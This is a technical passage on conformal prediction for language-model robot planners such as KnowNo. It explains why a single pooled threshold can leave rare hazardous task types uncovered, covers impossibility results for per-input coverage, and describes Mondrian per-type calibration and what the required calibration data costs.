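Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) prove in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* that, when the probabilities are correct, a single cutoff gives the smallest sets on average of any rule with the same overall coverage. Ren and colleagues cite this theorem as a reason to use the method, since they want the robot to offer people as few options as possible.

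The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to choose between two hypotheses, but an example shows the idea. Suppose a rule leaves out an option with probability 0.98 in some tasks and keeps an option with probability 0.28 in an equal number of other tasks. If the rule instead keeps the first option and drops the second, coverage rises and the average set size stays the same, because each option adds one to the size of its set however probable it is. The rule can then drop a few more options and return to its old coverage with smaller sets. A rule that allows such a swap cannot be the best one, so the best rule adds options from all tasks in order of probability, highest first, and stops when coverage reaches 90 percent.

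Hard tasks come last in this order. In the example with clear and ambiguous tasks, the first option covers a clear task with probability 0.98 but an ambiguous one with probability only 0.28. Reaching 90 percent coverage on ambiguous tasks would take all four options, since three reach only 0.78 together, and would raise the average set size from 1.0 to 1.3 options. The overall target does not require these extra options, so a rule that minimizes average set size leaves them out.

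The rule with the smallest average set size that still meets the 90 percent target covers the ambiguous type even less often. Because many scores are tied at the cutoff, keeping the 0.28 option in every ambiguous task gives 91 percent coverage, more than the target. Sadinle and colleagues note that when scores are tied, the smallest rule may have to choose at random among the tied options. Here it would keep the 0.28 option in only 64 percent of ambiguous tasks and return an empty set in the others. Coverage would be 18 percent on the ambiguous type and exactly 90 percent across all tasks.

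Sadinle and colleagues warn that the rule can be right about a common class almost all the time while its coverage of a rare one is very low. In their example, the common class makes up 95 percent of cases and the rare one 5 percent, and the rule has to tell them apart using a single measurement that tends to be higher for the rare class. Working through their example with a 90 percent target gives about 94 percent coverage for the common class and 9 percent for the rare one. About 58 percent of rare cases get an empty set, and the remaining third get a set containing only the common class. If the two classes were actions, the robot would go ahead with the wrong one in that last third. Sadinle and colleagues respond by setting a separate coverage level and cutoff for each class, and a later section applies this approach to task types.

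*Set-valued classification* (2021), a survey of methods that return sets of labels, points out that error and set size can be limited either on average or for each input, and that these choices lead to different optimal rules. If the error is limited for each input, the best rule keeps the most probable options until their probabilities add up to 90 percent. It would keep one option in the clear tasks and all four in the ambiguous ones. If only the average error is limited, the best rule is the single cutoff, so an owner who asks for the fewest options at 90 percent overall is in effect asking for that cutoff.

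Ren and colleagues made a rough comparison of the two approaches. Their baseline, Simple Set, adds up confidences as the rule for each input does, but without conformal calibration. In the kitchen trials, it needed help in 81 percent of tasks to match the planning success that KnowNo, with its single cutoff, reached with help in 67 percent. The single cutoff did better on this measure, but matching the methods on average success doesn't show whether the questions it saved came from clear tasks, where they weren't needed, or from ambiguous ones.

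### What the guarantee allows in KnowNo's kitchen

The kitchen trials are a good place to apply the bound because Ren and colleagues describe the task mix. A mobile robot stood at an office counter with three objects on it, near a microwave, a portable stove, drawers and waste bins. Each instruction came from one of seven types, all equally likely:

1. Plain requests with one right answer, such as "Bring me a Coke".
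2. Indirect requests with one right answer, such as a wish for a healthy fruit when the only fruit is an apple.
3. Plain requests with several right answers, such as a cola when there is both Coke and Pepsi.
4. Indirect requests with several right answers, such as "something with a kick", which could be an energy drink or jalapeño chips.
5. Requests that leave out a place, such as which drawer.
6. Unsafe requests, such as "Place the bowl on the stove, please", where one of the possible readings is dangerous.
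7. Requests with a pronoun that the robot has to work out, such as being told to dispose of "it" when there is a sponge and a bag of chips.

Each of the seven task types makes up 14.3 percent of tasks. The target coverage was 85 percent, so the allowed miss rate, alpha, is 15 percent, slightly more than the share of any one type. The guarantee can therefore hold with zero coverage on the unsafe type if coverage on the other six is at least 99.2 percent, because 6/7 × 0.992 is 85 percent. With a 90 percent target, the miss rate on unsafe requests could not have exceeded 70 percent.

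KnowNo's procedure covers somewhat more tasks than its stated guarantee requires. Its stricter threshold covers 89 percent of tasks on average, so it misses an average of 11 percent. Unsafe requests make up 14.3 percent of tasks in the experiment, so even if every miss fell on them, their coverage would average at least 23 percent. Few people would accept that level for a stove. The minimum also depends on the experiment's chosen share of unsafe requests. In a home where one request in a hundred is unsafe, the minimum falls to zero, and the 85 percent guarantee can hold with every unsafe request missed, as long as coverage of the other tasks reaches 85.9 percent.

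The planner succeeded in 87 percent of trials, up from 62 percent without help, but this figure combines all seven task types and narrows down the success rate on unsafe requests very little. If the trials followed the stated mix, the planner could have been right on anywhere from about 9 percent of unsafe requests, if they accounted for all of the 13 percent of trials that failed, to 100 percent, if they accounted for none. Neither extreme is likely. The guarantee permits zero coverage on unsafe requests, but nothing in Ren and colleagues' results suggests that the planner did badly on them. A later section reports on subsequent studies that measured coverage by task type in other systems.

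Some evidence suggests that task types differ in difficulty, which makes uneven coverage possible. In a separate simulation of a robot arm moving blocks and bowls, Ren and colleagues calibrated each of three kinds of ambiguity on its own, with the same 85 percent target. The robot asked for help in 18 percent of tasks when the ambiguity was in the name of an object ("receptacle" for a bowl), in 69 percent when it was in a position ("next to"), and in 79 percent when it was in a number ("a few blocks"). A single threshold calibrated on all three kinds together would probably have covered the object names more than 85 percent of the time and at least one of the other kinds less.

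One of the published kitchen examples shows how an under-covered task can be counted as a success. A Sprite, a bag of chips and a Coke are on the counter, which has a top drawer and a middle drawer, and the person says "Put the soda in the drawer." KnowNo's set contained only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, and the robot did not ask. The person did want that, so the task counts as correct. But in this experiment the person was equally likely to mean either drawer, so a robot that always responds this way is wrong at least half the time, without ever asking. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the language model's bias towards top drawers. Calibration cannot correct such a bias in one type of task as long as the overall success rate meets its target.

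### Rare types that are easy

Coverage on a rare task type can be far above or far below the average, because the type has little effect on that average. Suppose that in the earlier calibration set of 380 routine tasks and 20 rare ones, the rare tasks are easy, such as requests to switch off a lamp, and have the 20 lowest scores. The threshold is still the 361st smallest score, so it covers all 20 rare tasks and 341 of the 380 routine ones (89.7 percent). When the rare tasks were hazardous and all missed, routine coverage was 95.0 percent. Coverage on the rare type can thus run from 0 to 100 percent while routine coverage changes by about five points and total coverage stays at 90.25 percent.

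For the same reason, coverage of a hard task type cannot fall far below the average if that type is common. If 95 percent of tasks are hard, alpha/p is 10.5 percent, so the planner must cover at least 89.5 percent of them. The cutoff then falls low enough to reach that coverage, and the few easy tasks get more coverage than they need.

Extra coverage on an easy task type is harmless when the set contains only the correct action, but it can lead to needless questions when the set also includes a wrong one. Suppose the model is underconfident on one rare type, where it always gives the correct action 0.60 and a wrong one 0.30, and the pooled cutoff is 0.25. Both actions are in the set every time, so coverage is 100 percent, but the robot always asks for help even though its first choice is always right. A cutoff set from that type's tasks alone would be 0.60, which would leave only the correct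 action in the set, and the robot would stop asking.

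## Why coverage cannot be guaranteed for every individual task

The planners in the last section compared every task with one cutoff. A cleverer rule could guarantee coverage for each exact combination of scene, instruction and options, but only by keeping almost every option for almost every task. This guarantee, called input-conditional coverage, is the strongest an owner could ask for. The limit applies to all methods, conformal or not, however good the language model is.

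The proof has three premises. First, the calibration set is finite. Second, the guarantee has to hold for any relation between inputs and correct actions, because conformal prediction is meant to avoid assumptions about that relation. Third, inputs almost never repeat, so a new task's exact input is almost certainly missing from the calibration set.

Barber and colleagues credit the result to a 2012 paper by Vovk and a 2014 paper by Lei and Wasserman, and restate it as their Proposition 1. It concerns numerical answers, such as how far to open a drawer. If a method has input-conditional coverage for every distribution of tasks, its prediction interval has infinite average length at almost every input that never repeats. A similar argument gives a less extreme but equally discouraging number for a planner that chooses among five options.

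### The argument for a planner with five options

Let x be one input, such as a counter with a plastic bowl and a metal bowl and the instruction "place the plastic bowl in the microwave". Let p be the probability that a task has exactly this input, and let n be the number of calibration tasks. Let y be any of the five options, even an absurd one such as putting the metal bowl in the microwave.

1. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one except that, at input x, the correct action is always y.
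2. The guarantee holds in every possible world, including this one. So in the second world, the prediction set for x contains y with probability at least 1 − alpha.
3. The two worlds produce different calibration sets only if x turns up among the n calibration tasks. The probability of that is at most np.
4. The method works only from the calibration set and the new input. When the calibration sets are the same, it returns the same prediction set in both worlds. In the real world, it must therefore keep y with probability at least 1 − alpha − np.

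Because y was arbitrary, this bound applies to all five options. If np is negligible and alpha is 0.10, the method keeps each option at least 90 percent of the time, so the set contains at least 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 options on average.

The set also has to contain two or more options at least 87.5 percent of the time. If it does so with probability q, its average size is at most 5q + (1 − q), which reaches 4.5 only if q is at least 0.875. The robot can therefore act alone at such an input at most 12.5 percent of the time, and it reaches that limit only if it picks its single option at random. If it always acts on the model's top-ranked option, the limit is 10 percent, because the other four options are all missing from the set whenever it acts alone.

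These percentages are averages over the calibration sets that an owner might have collected. At the 85 percent target of the KnowNo kitchen trials, the limit on acting alone would be 18.75 percent. KnowNo acted without help on about a third of its tasks, which was possible because its guarantee holds only on average across tasks.

The step from one distribution of tasks to the other fails if x has zero probability, as it effectively does when the input includes a camera image or a measured distance. A guarantee then places no constraint on x alone, so the method's answer for x can change without violating it. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this problem by considering a distribution in which a tiny fraction ε of tasks are exactly x with the correct action y, and the rest come from the real distribution. Now x has positive probability and the guarantee applies to it. A calibration set of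 n tasks includes one of the added tasks with probability at most nε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the method must keep y for task x at least 1 − alpha of the time, even when calibrated only on real tasks.

### Why easy tasks do not escape

Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that a method with guaranteed coverage for every individual task cannot return small sets on easy tasks and large sets only on strange ones. If the guarantee holds for every distribution, the method is uninformative on every distribution in which inputs never repeat, even where a sensible person would see no ambiguity. The method cannot distinguish an unambiguous distribution from one with an exception at x, because both produce the same calibration set.

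*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, by Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, gives a newer proof that makes the reason clearer. Dropping an option from the set amounts to a statistical test that rejects the claim that the option is correct. The coverage guarantee limits how often the test may reject a correct option, here to 10 percent, but small sets require a test that often rejects wrong ones. In the proof, they change the distribution at x so that all the options there are equally likely to be correct, which leaves the calibration data unchanged. An old result that they trace to Le Cam and Kraft then implies that the test can reject a randomly chosen option at most 10 percent of the time. So the planner can drop wrong options only about as often as it is allowed to drop right ones.

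The bound of 4.5 options is the best possible, because the deliberately useless method from an earlier section achieves it. That method keeps all five options with probability 90 percent and none otherwise, so its average set size is exactly 4.5, and it covers every input at the required rate. It does not use the calibration data or the language model.

An owner also cannot check coverage at a single input by experiment, because an input that turns up once gives only one observation, either a hit or a miss. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) points out that anyone can measure a prediction method's coverage on held-out data. That works for the average over tasks, because 400 held-out tasks give 400 observations of it.

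### Instructions are made of words, and words repeat

An engineer might object that text is not like a measured distance, because there are finitely many instructions of any given length and each has some positive probability. People often say "bring me a Coke", for example.

This is why the bound includes np, the expected number of times the input appears in the calibration set. For n = 400, alpha = 0.10 and five options, the argument gives:

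| Probability of the exact input | np | Each option kept at least | Average set at least | Two or more options at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 | 89.6% | 4.48 options | 87% of the time |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | 86% | 4.3 options | 82.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 50% | 2.5 options | 37.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | no bound | no bound | no bound |

If an input makes up one in 100,000 tasks, discreteness makes almost no difference. If it makes up one in a hundred, the argument no longer rules out coverage for each input, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that such coverage is possible in principle. The owner computes a separate threshold for each input from the calibration tasks with exactly that input. With a 90 percent target, this takes at least nine such tasks, and with fewer the method keeps every option. An input that makes up 1 percent of tasks appears only about four times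 in 400 calibration tasks, so the robot would still nearly always ask for help.

Collecting more data helps only with common inputs. An owner would need about 900,000 calibration tasks to see a one-in-100,000 input nine times. Ren and colleagues report labelling 400 single-step tasks in an hour and a half. At that speed, labelling 900,000 would take about 3,400 hours, and many inputs are rarer than one in 100,000.

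The planner's input includes the spoken sentence, the scene description and the options that the model generated, so "bring me a Coke" with a Sprite, a sponge and an apple on the counter is a different input from the same words with a Pepsi there. If the owner ignored the scene and counted all tasks with that sentence as one case, the guarantee would hold only on average over the scenes.

Real instructions are a mixture of a few common inputs and many rare ones. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) extends Vovk's theorem to such mixtures when the answers are numerical. Suppose that inputs that each occur less than once in 100,000 tasks together make up 70 percent of all tasks, that there are 400 calibration tasks, and that the target is 90 percent. For each of these rare inputs, a method with input-conditional coverage then returns an infinite interval for at least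 77 percent of calibration sets. It may still return finite intervals for the common inputs, which make up the other 30 percent of tasks.

The paper proves a similar result for whole environments, such as the homes where a household robot works. A manufacturer might calibrate in m homes and want to promise that, in each new home, with 90 percent probability, at least 90 percent of predictions will be right. If no home is likely to turn up twice, keeping this promise requires infinite intervals most of the time. The proof assumes that the interval's width depends on the home but not on the task. The paper does provide methods that guarantee coverage on average over homes.

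### What stronger assumptions would allow

The theorem depends heavily on requiring the guarantee to hold for any distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues show this with the textbook 90 percent prediction interval from linear regression. If the answer is a linear function of the features plus normally distributed noise with the same spread everywhere, the interval covers the answer exactly 90 percent of the time at every input, even when the data set is finite and no input repeats. If the true relation has a kink at some input, coverage there can be far below 90 percent, and the kink may not be detectable from the data.

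A planner can get input-conditional coverage without any calibration by adding options until their confidences total at least 90 percent, but this relies on the model's confidences being the true probabilities at every input.

A weaker assumption is smoothness, which means that similar inputs have similar probabilities for each answer, so a method can learn about a new input from its neighbors. Barber and colleagues describe a large literature on methods that use smoothness to achieve input-conditional coverage in the limit of infinite data. As the data set grows, these methods average over smaller neighborhoods, and coverage at each input approaches the target. These results do not guarantee coverage at each input with 400 tasks.

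For a planner that works with language, the harder question is which tasks count as similar. "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" and "put the metal bowl in the microwave" differ by one word, so a measure based on shared words would treat them as close neighbors. A measure based on the lists of numbers that language models use to represent sentences might do the same. Yet the robot should carry out the first instruction and refuse the second. Negations and small changes in the scene, such as a child's hand near the stove, cause the same problem. If smoothness fails anywhere, it is likely to fail near hazards, where a small change in wording or scene matters most.

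Even with a good measure of similarity between tasks, an owner needs at least nine neighboring calibration tasks to set a usable threshold at 90 percent. With 400 calibration tasks, a neighborhood therefore has to contain more than 2 percent of everything the robot is asked to do. If coverage varies by at most two percentage points within that neighborhood, 90 percent on average means at least 88 percent at every input in it. The owner can't confirm the two-point limit from the data, for the same reason that nobody can measure coverage at a single input.

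Coverage at individual inputs can still be good. In the simulation by Romano and colleagues, the score that adds up probabilities reached its target even in the worst slice of inputs when the probabilities were right. A good model with a good score may give good coverage on nearly every task, but the theorem means the owner cannot guarantee this without assuming something about the model or the tasks. Barber and colleagues leave open whether a method could have a strong guarantee when the distribution is well behaved and still guarantee marginal coverage when it is not.

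### Coverage in every subgroup above a minimum size

An owner could ask for 90 percent coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a minimum share of tasks, delta, say 5 percent, instead of for every single input. Barber and colleagues call this approximate conditional coverage. The subgroups can be any at all, including ones the owner has never thought of, such as requests made after dark that involve glass. This seems to fix the problem of the microwave tasks, because only groups smaller than delta could go entirely uncovered.

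As an earlier section showed, 99.5 percent overall coverage ensures at least 90 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least 5 percent of tasks. More generally, a marginal level of 1 − alpha × delta ensures at least 1 − alpha coverage in every group with a share of at least delta. The 99.5 percent level needs at least 199 calibration tasks, since (n + 1) × 0.995 must not exceed n, the number of calibration tasks. With exactly 199, the threshold is the highest score in the set, so one mislabelled task can determine how often the robot asks for help. Protecting groups as small as 1 percent of tasks would require a 99.9 percent level and at least 999 calibration tasks.

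It is a crude solution, since it makes the planner more cautious about everything in order to protect a few tasks. Barber and colleagues set out to find something better, and their Theorem 2 shows that nothing essentially better exists. Let L(v) be the smallest average set size that achieves marginal coverage v for somebody who knows the true probabilities. If inputs never repeat, any method with approximate conditional coverage for all distributions has an average set size of at least

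the minimum, over c between 0 and 1, of (1 − alpha)/(1 − c × alpha) × L(1 − c × alpha × delta).

At c = 1, this is the size of the sets from the strict marginal guarantee. At c = 0, it is the size of the sets from the useless method that keeps everything or nothing. For values in between, the method aims for even higher marginal coverage and then replaces some of its sets, chosen at random, with empty ones. A planner gains little from this because an empty set also stops the robot.

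The two-type example from the last section shows how much larger the sets must be to reach 99.5 percent coverage. In 90 percent of tasks, the clear ones, one option has probability 0.98, and we now assume that the other four have probability 0.005 each. In the remaining 10 percent, the ambiguous ones, four options have probabilities between 0.22 and 0.28. Keeping one option in clear tasks and four in ambiguous ones gives 98.2 percent coverage with 1.3 options on average. The other 1.3 points must come from the unlikely options in clear tasks. Adding one of these to every clear task raises coverage by only 0.45 points and the average set size by 0.9, so the average set grows to 3.9 options.

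The formula reaches its minimum at c = 1 here, so 3.9 is a lower bound on the average set size for every method. Barber and colleagues state the theorem for the length of intervals, but the proof also works for the number of options. With an average that large, sets contain two or more options in at least 72.5 percent of tasks. An owner who knew in advance which tasks were ambiguous could reach 90 percent coverage on both types with an average of 1.3 options, and the robot would ask for help in 10 percent of tasks.

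### Why arbitrary subgroups are so demanding

The definition mentions only subgroups of inputs, such as requests that involve glass. The proof of Theorem 2 relies on a lemma showing that the method must also cover 90 percent of any collection of tasks defined by both the input and the correct action, as long as the collection makes up at least 5 percent of tasks. That includes the collection of tasks in which the least likely action was correct.

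The argument uses an imagined world where every task comes from a very long list of real tasks, half drawn from inside the collection and half from outside it. The halves are weighted so that the collection has the same share as before. No two tasks on the list have the same input, so the input identifies the task and therefore its correct action. In this world, the listed tasks from the collection correspond to a subgroup of inputs, so the guarantee applies to them. The owner's n + 1 tasks look the same as in the real world unless a list entry comes up twice, which has negligible probability if the list is long enough. The method must therefore also cover the collection in the real world.

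If a method's sets do not depend on chance or on the calibration data, the tasks on which it misses must make up less than 5 percent of all tasks. Otherwise they would form a collection with zero coverage, which would contradict the lemma. Adding other tasks can bring this collection up to 5 percent of all tasks. The miss rate in it can then be at most 10 percent, so the method misses at most 0.5 percent of all tasks, which is the strict marginal level again. The formula with c allows for methods whose sets do vary, and for these the saving is small or zero.

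### How many subgroups are too many

Even when the guarantee applies only to a restricted family of subgroups, it becomes useless if the family is too rich. Barber and colleagues measure richness by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A family shatters a set of tasks if, for every subset of that set, some subgroup in the family includes the tasks in the subset and excludes the rest of the set. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter.

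Any family made up of three or more non-overlapping task types and the group of all tasks has VC dimension 2. It cannot shatter three tasks, because no group can hold two of them and leave out the third while other groups hold each of the two separately. Neighborhoods form a much richer family. If d numbers describe each task, the family of all balls (a ball is every task within some distance of some point) has VC dimension d + 1.

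Theorem 4 of Barber and colleagues shows that if the family of subgroups can shatter almost any set of 2n + 2 tasks, a method that covers every subgroup in the family whose share is at least delta does no better than the bound in Theorem 2. The number 2n + 2 comes from the list in the proof above. Tasks drawn from a list without replacement are still exchangeable, so n + 1 entries from inside the collection and n + 1 from outside are enough, and the family only needs a subgroup that separates them.

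With 400 calibration tasks, 2n + 2 is 802, so the theorem applies to balls once d reaches 801. Language models often represent a sentence with a thousand numbers or more. If similarity is measured on such a representation, an owner who asks for 90 percent coverage "on all tasks similar to any given one" may get nothing beyond the strict marginal guarantee. The theorem applies only to methods whose guarantees hold for all exchangeable data, as standard conformal guarantees do. For guarantees that hold only for independent draws, Barber and colleagues prove the same result only when the VC dimension is far above n², which is 160,000 here.

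Avoiding Theorem 4 is not enough to make the sets useful. Barber and colleagues also construct a method for restricted families, described in a later section, that uses the largest of several group thresholds. Theorem 5 shows that its sets are close to the best of their kind if the VC dimension is well below delta × n/log²(n), up to an unspecified constant. With n = 400 and delta = 0.05, this quantity is about 0.6, already less than the VC dimension of 2 for a handful of separate task types. The method's coverage still holds there, but the theorem gives no useful bound on the size of its sets. For balls in 1,024 dimensions, n would have to be nearly five million for the quantity to equal the VC dimension.

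### Limiting how uneven the misses are

Input-conditional coverage requires the miss rate to be at most alpha for every input, while marginal coverage requires only the average miss rate to be at most alpha. In *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, Lee and Ren (2025) instead control the L^k norm of the miss rate over all inputs, which is found by raising the miss rate at each input to the power k, averaging, and taking the kth root. This norm equals the average miss rate at k = 1 and approaches the maximum as k grows. They focus on k = 2, which penalizes a few very high miss rates more than many slightly raised ones.

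If a planner held the L² norm of its miss rates by task type to 0.10, a type with share p and miss rate m would have to satisfy p × m² ≤ 0.01. The microwave tasks, at 5 percent of all tasks, could then have a miss rate of at most 45 percent, whereas a marginal guarantee would allow 100 percent. For a type that makes up 1 percent of tasks, the limit is 100 percent, so the norm gives no protection. A higher-order norm would help with rarer types. Holding the L⁴ norm to 0.10 would lower the limit for the 1 percent type to about 32 percent.

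Lee and Ren report exact control for finite samples without assumptions about the distribution. This does not contradict the impossibility theorems because Lee and Ren control a smoothed function, in which each value is a weighted average of the miss rate over many inputs. The weights can be larger for inputs near a given point, or for inputs near a randomly shifted copy of the task's own input. They tested the method on simulations and a standard data set of abalone measurements. When ordinary conformal prediction already had good conditional coverage, their sets were about as small as the ones it produced.

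For a kitchen robot, the usefulness of the smoothed guarantee still depends on which requests count as similar. If the requests "near" the metal-bowl request are a hundred requests about plastic bowls, the smoothed miss rate can be low even if the robot misses on every metal bowl. The guarantee is valid for any weights the owner chooses, but it only protects against hazards that the weights separate from harmless tasks.

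### What remains possible

The argument for five options can be repeated with a whole group instead of one input. Suppose the group is all microwave tasks, which make up 5 percent of the total, and the correct action in a second world is different for every one of them. With 400 calibration tasks, np is 20, so the bound no longer rules anything out. The calibration set would contain about 20 microwave tasks with the changed answers, and the chance that it contains none is roughly one in a billion. A method can therefore tell the two worlds apart and respond to the difference.

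Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend that an owner condition on events that appear many times in the calibration data. If the owner divides the inputs into a few groups, a separate threshold for each group gives 90 percent coverage within that group, assuming only exchangeability. Each group needs at least nine calibration tasks, so 400 tasks can support at most 44 groups, and far fewer if the prediction sets must be small or some groups are rare.

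The owner has to choose the groups without looking at the calibration scores. Someone who first checks which tasks the planner missed and then puts them in a "difficult" group is choosing from all possible subgroups, so Theorem 2 applies. The microwave group avoids this problem because the owner can define it before collecting any tasks, knowing only that metal is unsafe in a microwave.

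## Calibrating each task type separately

An owner who defines a microwave group before looking at any scores can give that group its own threshold, a method called Mondrian calibration. The planner identifies the task type and uses the threshold computed only from calibration tasks of that type. Each type then gets 90 percent coverage, however easy or common the others are.

A web list of early papers on the method, *Conformal prediction (old series of working papers)*, includes "Mondrian Confidence Machine" by Vladimir Vovk, David Lindsay, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alex Gammerman. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the theory to work by Vovk and others from 2003 and 2005. According to the review *Conformal Prediction* (2020), the name "Mondrian" is a tribute to the Dutch painter Piet Mondrian, whose best-known paintings use black lines to divide the canvas into rectangles. A dissertation, *A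 comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024), notes that the method now called Mondrian conformal prediction was first called "Venn conformal prediction", while "Mondrian" had a different definition.

### The procedure for a planner

1. Write a rule that assigns every task to exactly one type. The rule may use only what the planner has before it chooses: the scene description, the instruction and the lettered options.
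2. Apply the rule to the calibration tasks.
3. Rank the nonconformity scores within each type. If type g has n_g tasks, its threshold q_g is the score whose rank is (n_g + 1)(1 − alpha), rounded up.
4. For a new task, apply the same rule, look up q_g, and use it to build the prediction set.
5. Act if the set contains one option, and ask otherwise.

KnowNo's prompts and language model can stay as they are. The rule that assigns types can be as simple as a check for the words "microwave" and "stove" in the instruction and the options, or a second model that classifies the request. The owner has to use the same rule in steps 2 and 4, even where it makes mistakes, because the guarantee covers the types as the rule assigns them. If the rule misses "warm up my soup", that request gets the routine threshold. A later section deals with misread types.

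Angelopoulos and colleagues allow task types to come from data separate from the calibration data. An owner can therefore run the planner on one batch of tasks, define types based on where it goes wrong, and calibrate on a fresh batch.

In a task with several steps, the planner has to determine the task type from the opening instruction and scene, because KnowNo applies one cutoff throughout a task. The planner cannot start with the routine cutoff and switch to the microwave cutoff when the microwave comes up at step three.

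*Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) points out that each task type may have its own nonconformity score, or even its own conformal algorithm, as well as its own threshold. For hazardous tasks, the owner could use a larger language model, or the score that adds up probabilities, and keep the setup that needs less compute for everything else.

### Why each type reaches its target

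The proof applies the earlier rank argument within one type. We list the n calibration tasks and the new task in order, note which positions hold tasks of type g, and suppose that the new task is of type g.

Swapping any two type-g tasks leaves type-g tasks in the same positions. By exchangeability, the new order is as likely as the old one. The type-g tasks are therefore exchangeable among themselves, even after we learn which positions they occupy.

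The earlier argument applies to the n_g + 1 scores of this type. Coverage is k/(n_g + 1), where k is the rank from step 3, which is at least 1 − alpha. If the type has too few tasks for a finite threshold, the set keeps every option and coverage is 100 percent. The bound holds whichever positions the type-g tasks occupy, so it also holds on average over those positions.

Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by less than 1/(n_g + 1). *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the same short proof but presents this upper bound as a lower bound. For its smallest group, with 32 examples, it reports an "effective coverage floor" of about 93 percent, which is the upper bound, 0.90 + 1/33. Average coverage is 30/33, or 90.9 percent.

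The rank argument requires only that tasks within each type be exchangeable, so each type's coverage is at least 90 percent regardless of how many calibration tasks of that type the owner collected or whether the proportions of types match those in the home. Coverage over all tasks is a weighted average of the types' coverages, so it is also at least 90 percent for any mix of types.

### The two worked examples again

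In the earlier example with clear and ambiguous tasks, the robot used a pooled cutoff of 0.28. It never asked for help and was right on only 28 percent of ambiguous tasks. With separate cutoffs and plenty of calibration data, the cutoff for clear tasks is 0.98, because the correct action receives that confidence in 98 percent of them. On clear tasks, the robot still keeps one option and acts without asking for help.

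On ambiguous tasks, the three most likely options include the correct one only 78 percent of the time, so the cutoff has to drop to 0.22. The set then contains all four options, and the robot asks for help every time. One task in ten is ambiguous, so the robot asks for help on 10 percent of all tasks. Coverage rises from 28 to 100 percent on ambiguous tasks, and from 91 to 98.2 percent overall.

With 400 calibration tasks, of which 40 are ambiguous, the ambiguous threshold is the 37th smallest score. The prediction set keeps all four options if the least likely option was correct in at least four of the 40 tasks. About one calibration set in seventy has fewer than four such tasks. The robot then still asks, but it offers three options, which include the correct one in 78 percent of ambiguous tasks.

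The other example had 380 routine and 20 hazardous calibration tasks, and every hazardous task scored above the pooled threshold. Separate thresholds are the 343rd smallest routine score and the 19th smallest hazardous one. They change which calibration tasks lose their correct action:

| Task type | Tasks | Missed with the pooled threshold | Missed with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 380 | 19 | 37 |
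| Hazardous | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| All | 400 | 39 | 38 |

The total barely changes, but the robot now makes nearly twice as many routine misses. An owner who finds that unacceptable can set alpha to 0.05 for routine tasks, which reduces routine misses to 18. The robot will then ask more questions about both types.

### How many examples a type needs

Each task type now needs at least (1 − alpha)/alpha calibration tasks of its own, which is 9 at a 90 percent target, 19 at 95 percent and 99 at 99 percent. With fewer, the robot always asks for help on tasks of that type.

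The minimum buys very little. With 20 hazardous examples at a 90 percent target, the threshold is the second-highest score, so two unusual tasks can decide it. The Beta distribution from an earlier section gives the spread of coverage, assuming independent draws within the type and no ties:

| Examples of the type | Threshold for 90 percent on average | Average coverage | One calibration set in 20 gives less than | Threshold for 90 percent with 99 percent confidence |
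|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19th smallest | 90.5% | 78.4% | None, always ask |
| 50 | 46th smallest | 90.2% | 82.6% | 50th smallest |
| 100 | 91st smallest | 90.1% | 84.8% | 97th smallest |
| 400 | 361st smallest | 90.0% | 87.5% | 374th smallest |

The last column applies KnowNo's calibration-conditional guarantee to one task type instead of all tasks together. At a 90 percent coverage target, the guarantee needs at least 44 examples of that type. With 20, even setting the threshold at the highest score gives only 88 percent confidence that coverage reaches the target.

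According to the R package paper *pintervals* (2026), the number of calibration points in each group is the factor that limits how small the sets can be. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) notes that Mondrian calibration can vary greatly when there are many groups or when some have few calibration examples. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes, which typically puts coverage between 88 and 92 percent. By that guideline, a planner with a separate threshold for each task type would need about 1,000 points per type.

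KnowNo's kitchen had seven equally common task types and 400 calibration tasks, about 57 of each type. If Ren and colleagues had set a separate threshold for each type at their 85 percent target, each type's coverage would have had a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points across calibration sets, compared with 1.8 points for the pooled threshold. To keep their 99 percent confidence of meeting the target for each type, they would have had to use the 55th smallest of 57 scores, which gives average coverage of about 95 percent, compared with 89 percent for the pooled threshold. The robot would have asked for help more often, but the published results don't show how much more.

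### Collecting extra examples of rare types

A type that makes up 1 percent of tasks appears about four times in a random calibration set of 400, and only about one such set in fifty would contain the nine examples needed for a finite threshold. The proof doesn't depend on the proportions of the types, so the owner can deliberately collect more examples of the rare one.

The labelling times that Ren and colleagues report work out at 13.5 seconds for a single-step task and 36 seconds for a multi-step one. At those speeds, getting 100 hazardous examples costs:

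| How the owner collects them | Tasks to label | Single-step | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tasks only | 100 | 22.5 minutes | 1 hour |
| Random tasks, 5% hazardous | about 2,000 | 7.5 hours | 20 hours |
| Random tasks, 1% hazardous | about 10,000 | 37.5 hours | 100 hours |

Labelling is the easy part, at least for a research team. Ren and colleagues wrote templates for their scenes, goals and instructions, and a program drew tasks from them at random, so a small change to the program would have produced more unsafe requests. In a real home, somebody has to set up the scenes or wait for them. The examples also have to resemble the hazardous tasks that the robot will meet, because a hundred photographs of the same two bowls, with the same instruction, would support a guarantee only about those two bowls.

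Ren and colleagues imagine that a deployed robot could collect its calibration data from its user, who would tell it what they meant. A robot with no threshold for a task type asks about every task of that type, and each answer is a label. If a home produces one hazardous request a day and the owner decides in advance to collect 50 answers, the robot will ask about every hazardous request for about seven weeks and then have its 50 examples. This works only while the robot asks every time. Once it starts acting alone on some tasks, those tasks produce no labels, and the tasks it still asks about are no longer a fair sample.

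The owner should not compute a pooled threshold from a calibration set enriched with hazardous tasks. If half of the calibration tasks are hazardous but only one in twenty tasks in actual use is, the pooled guarantee holds for a mix of tasks that the robot never faces.

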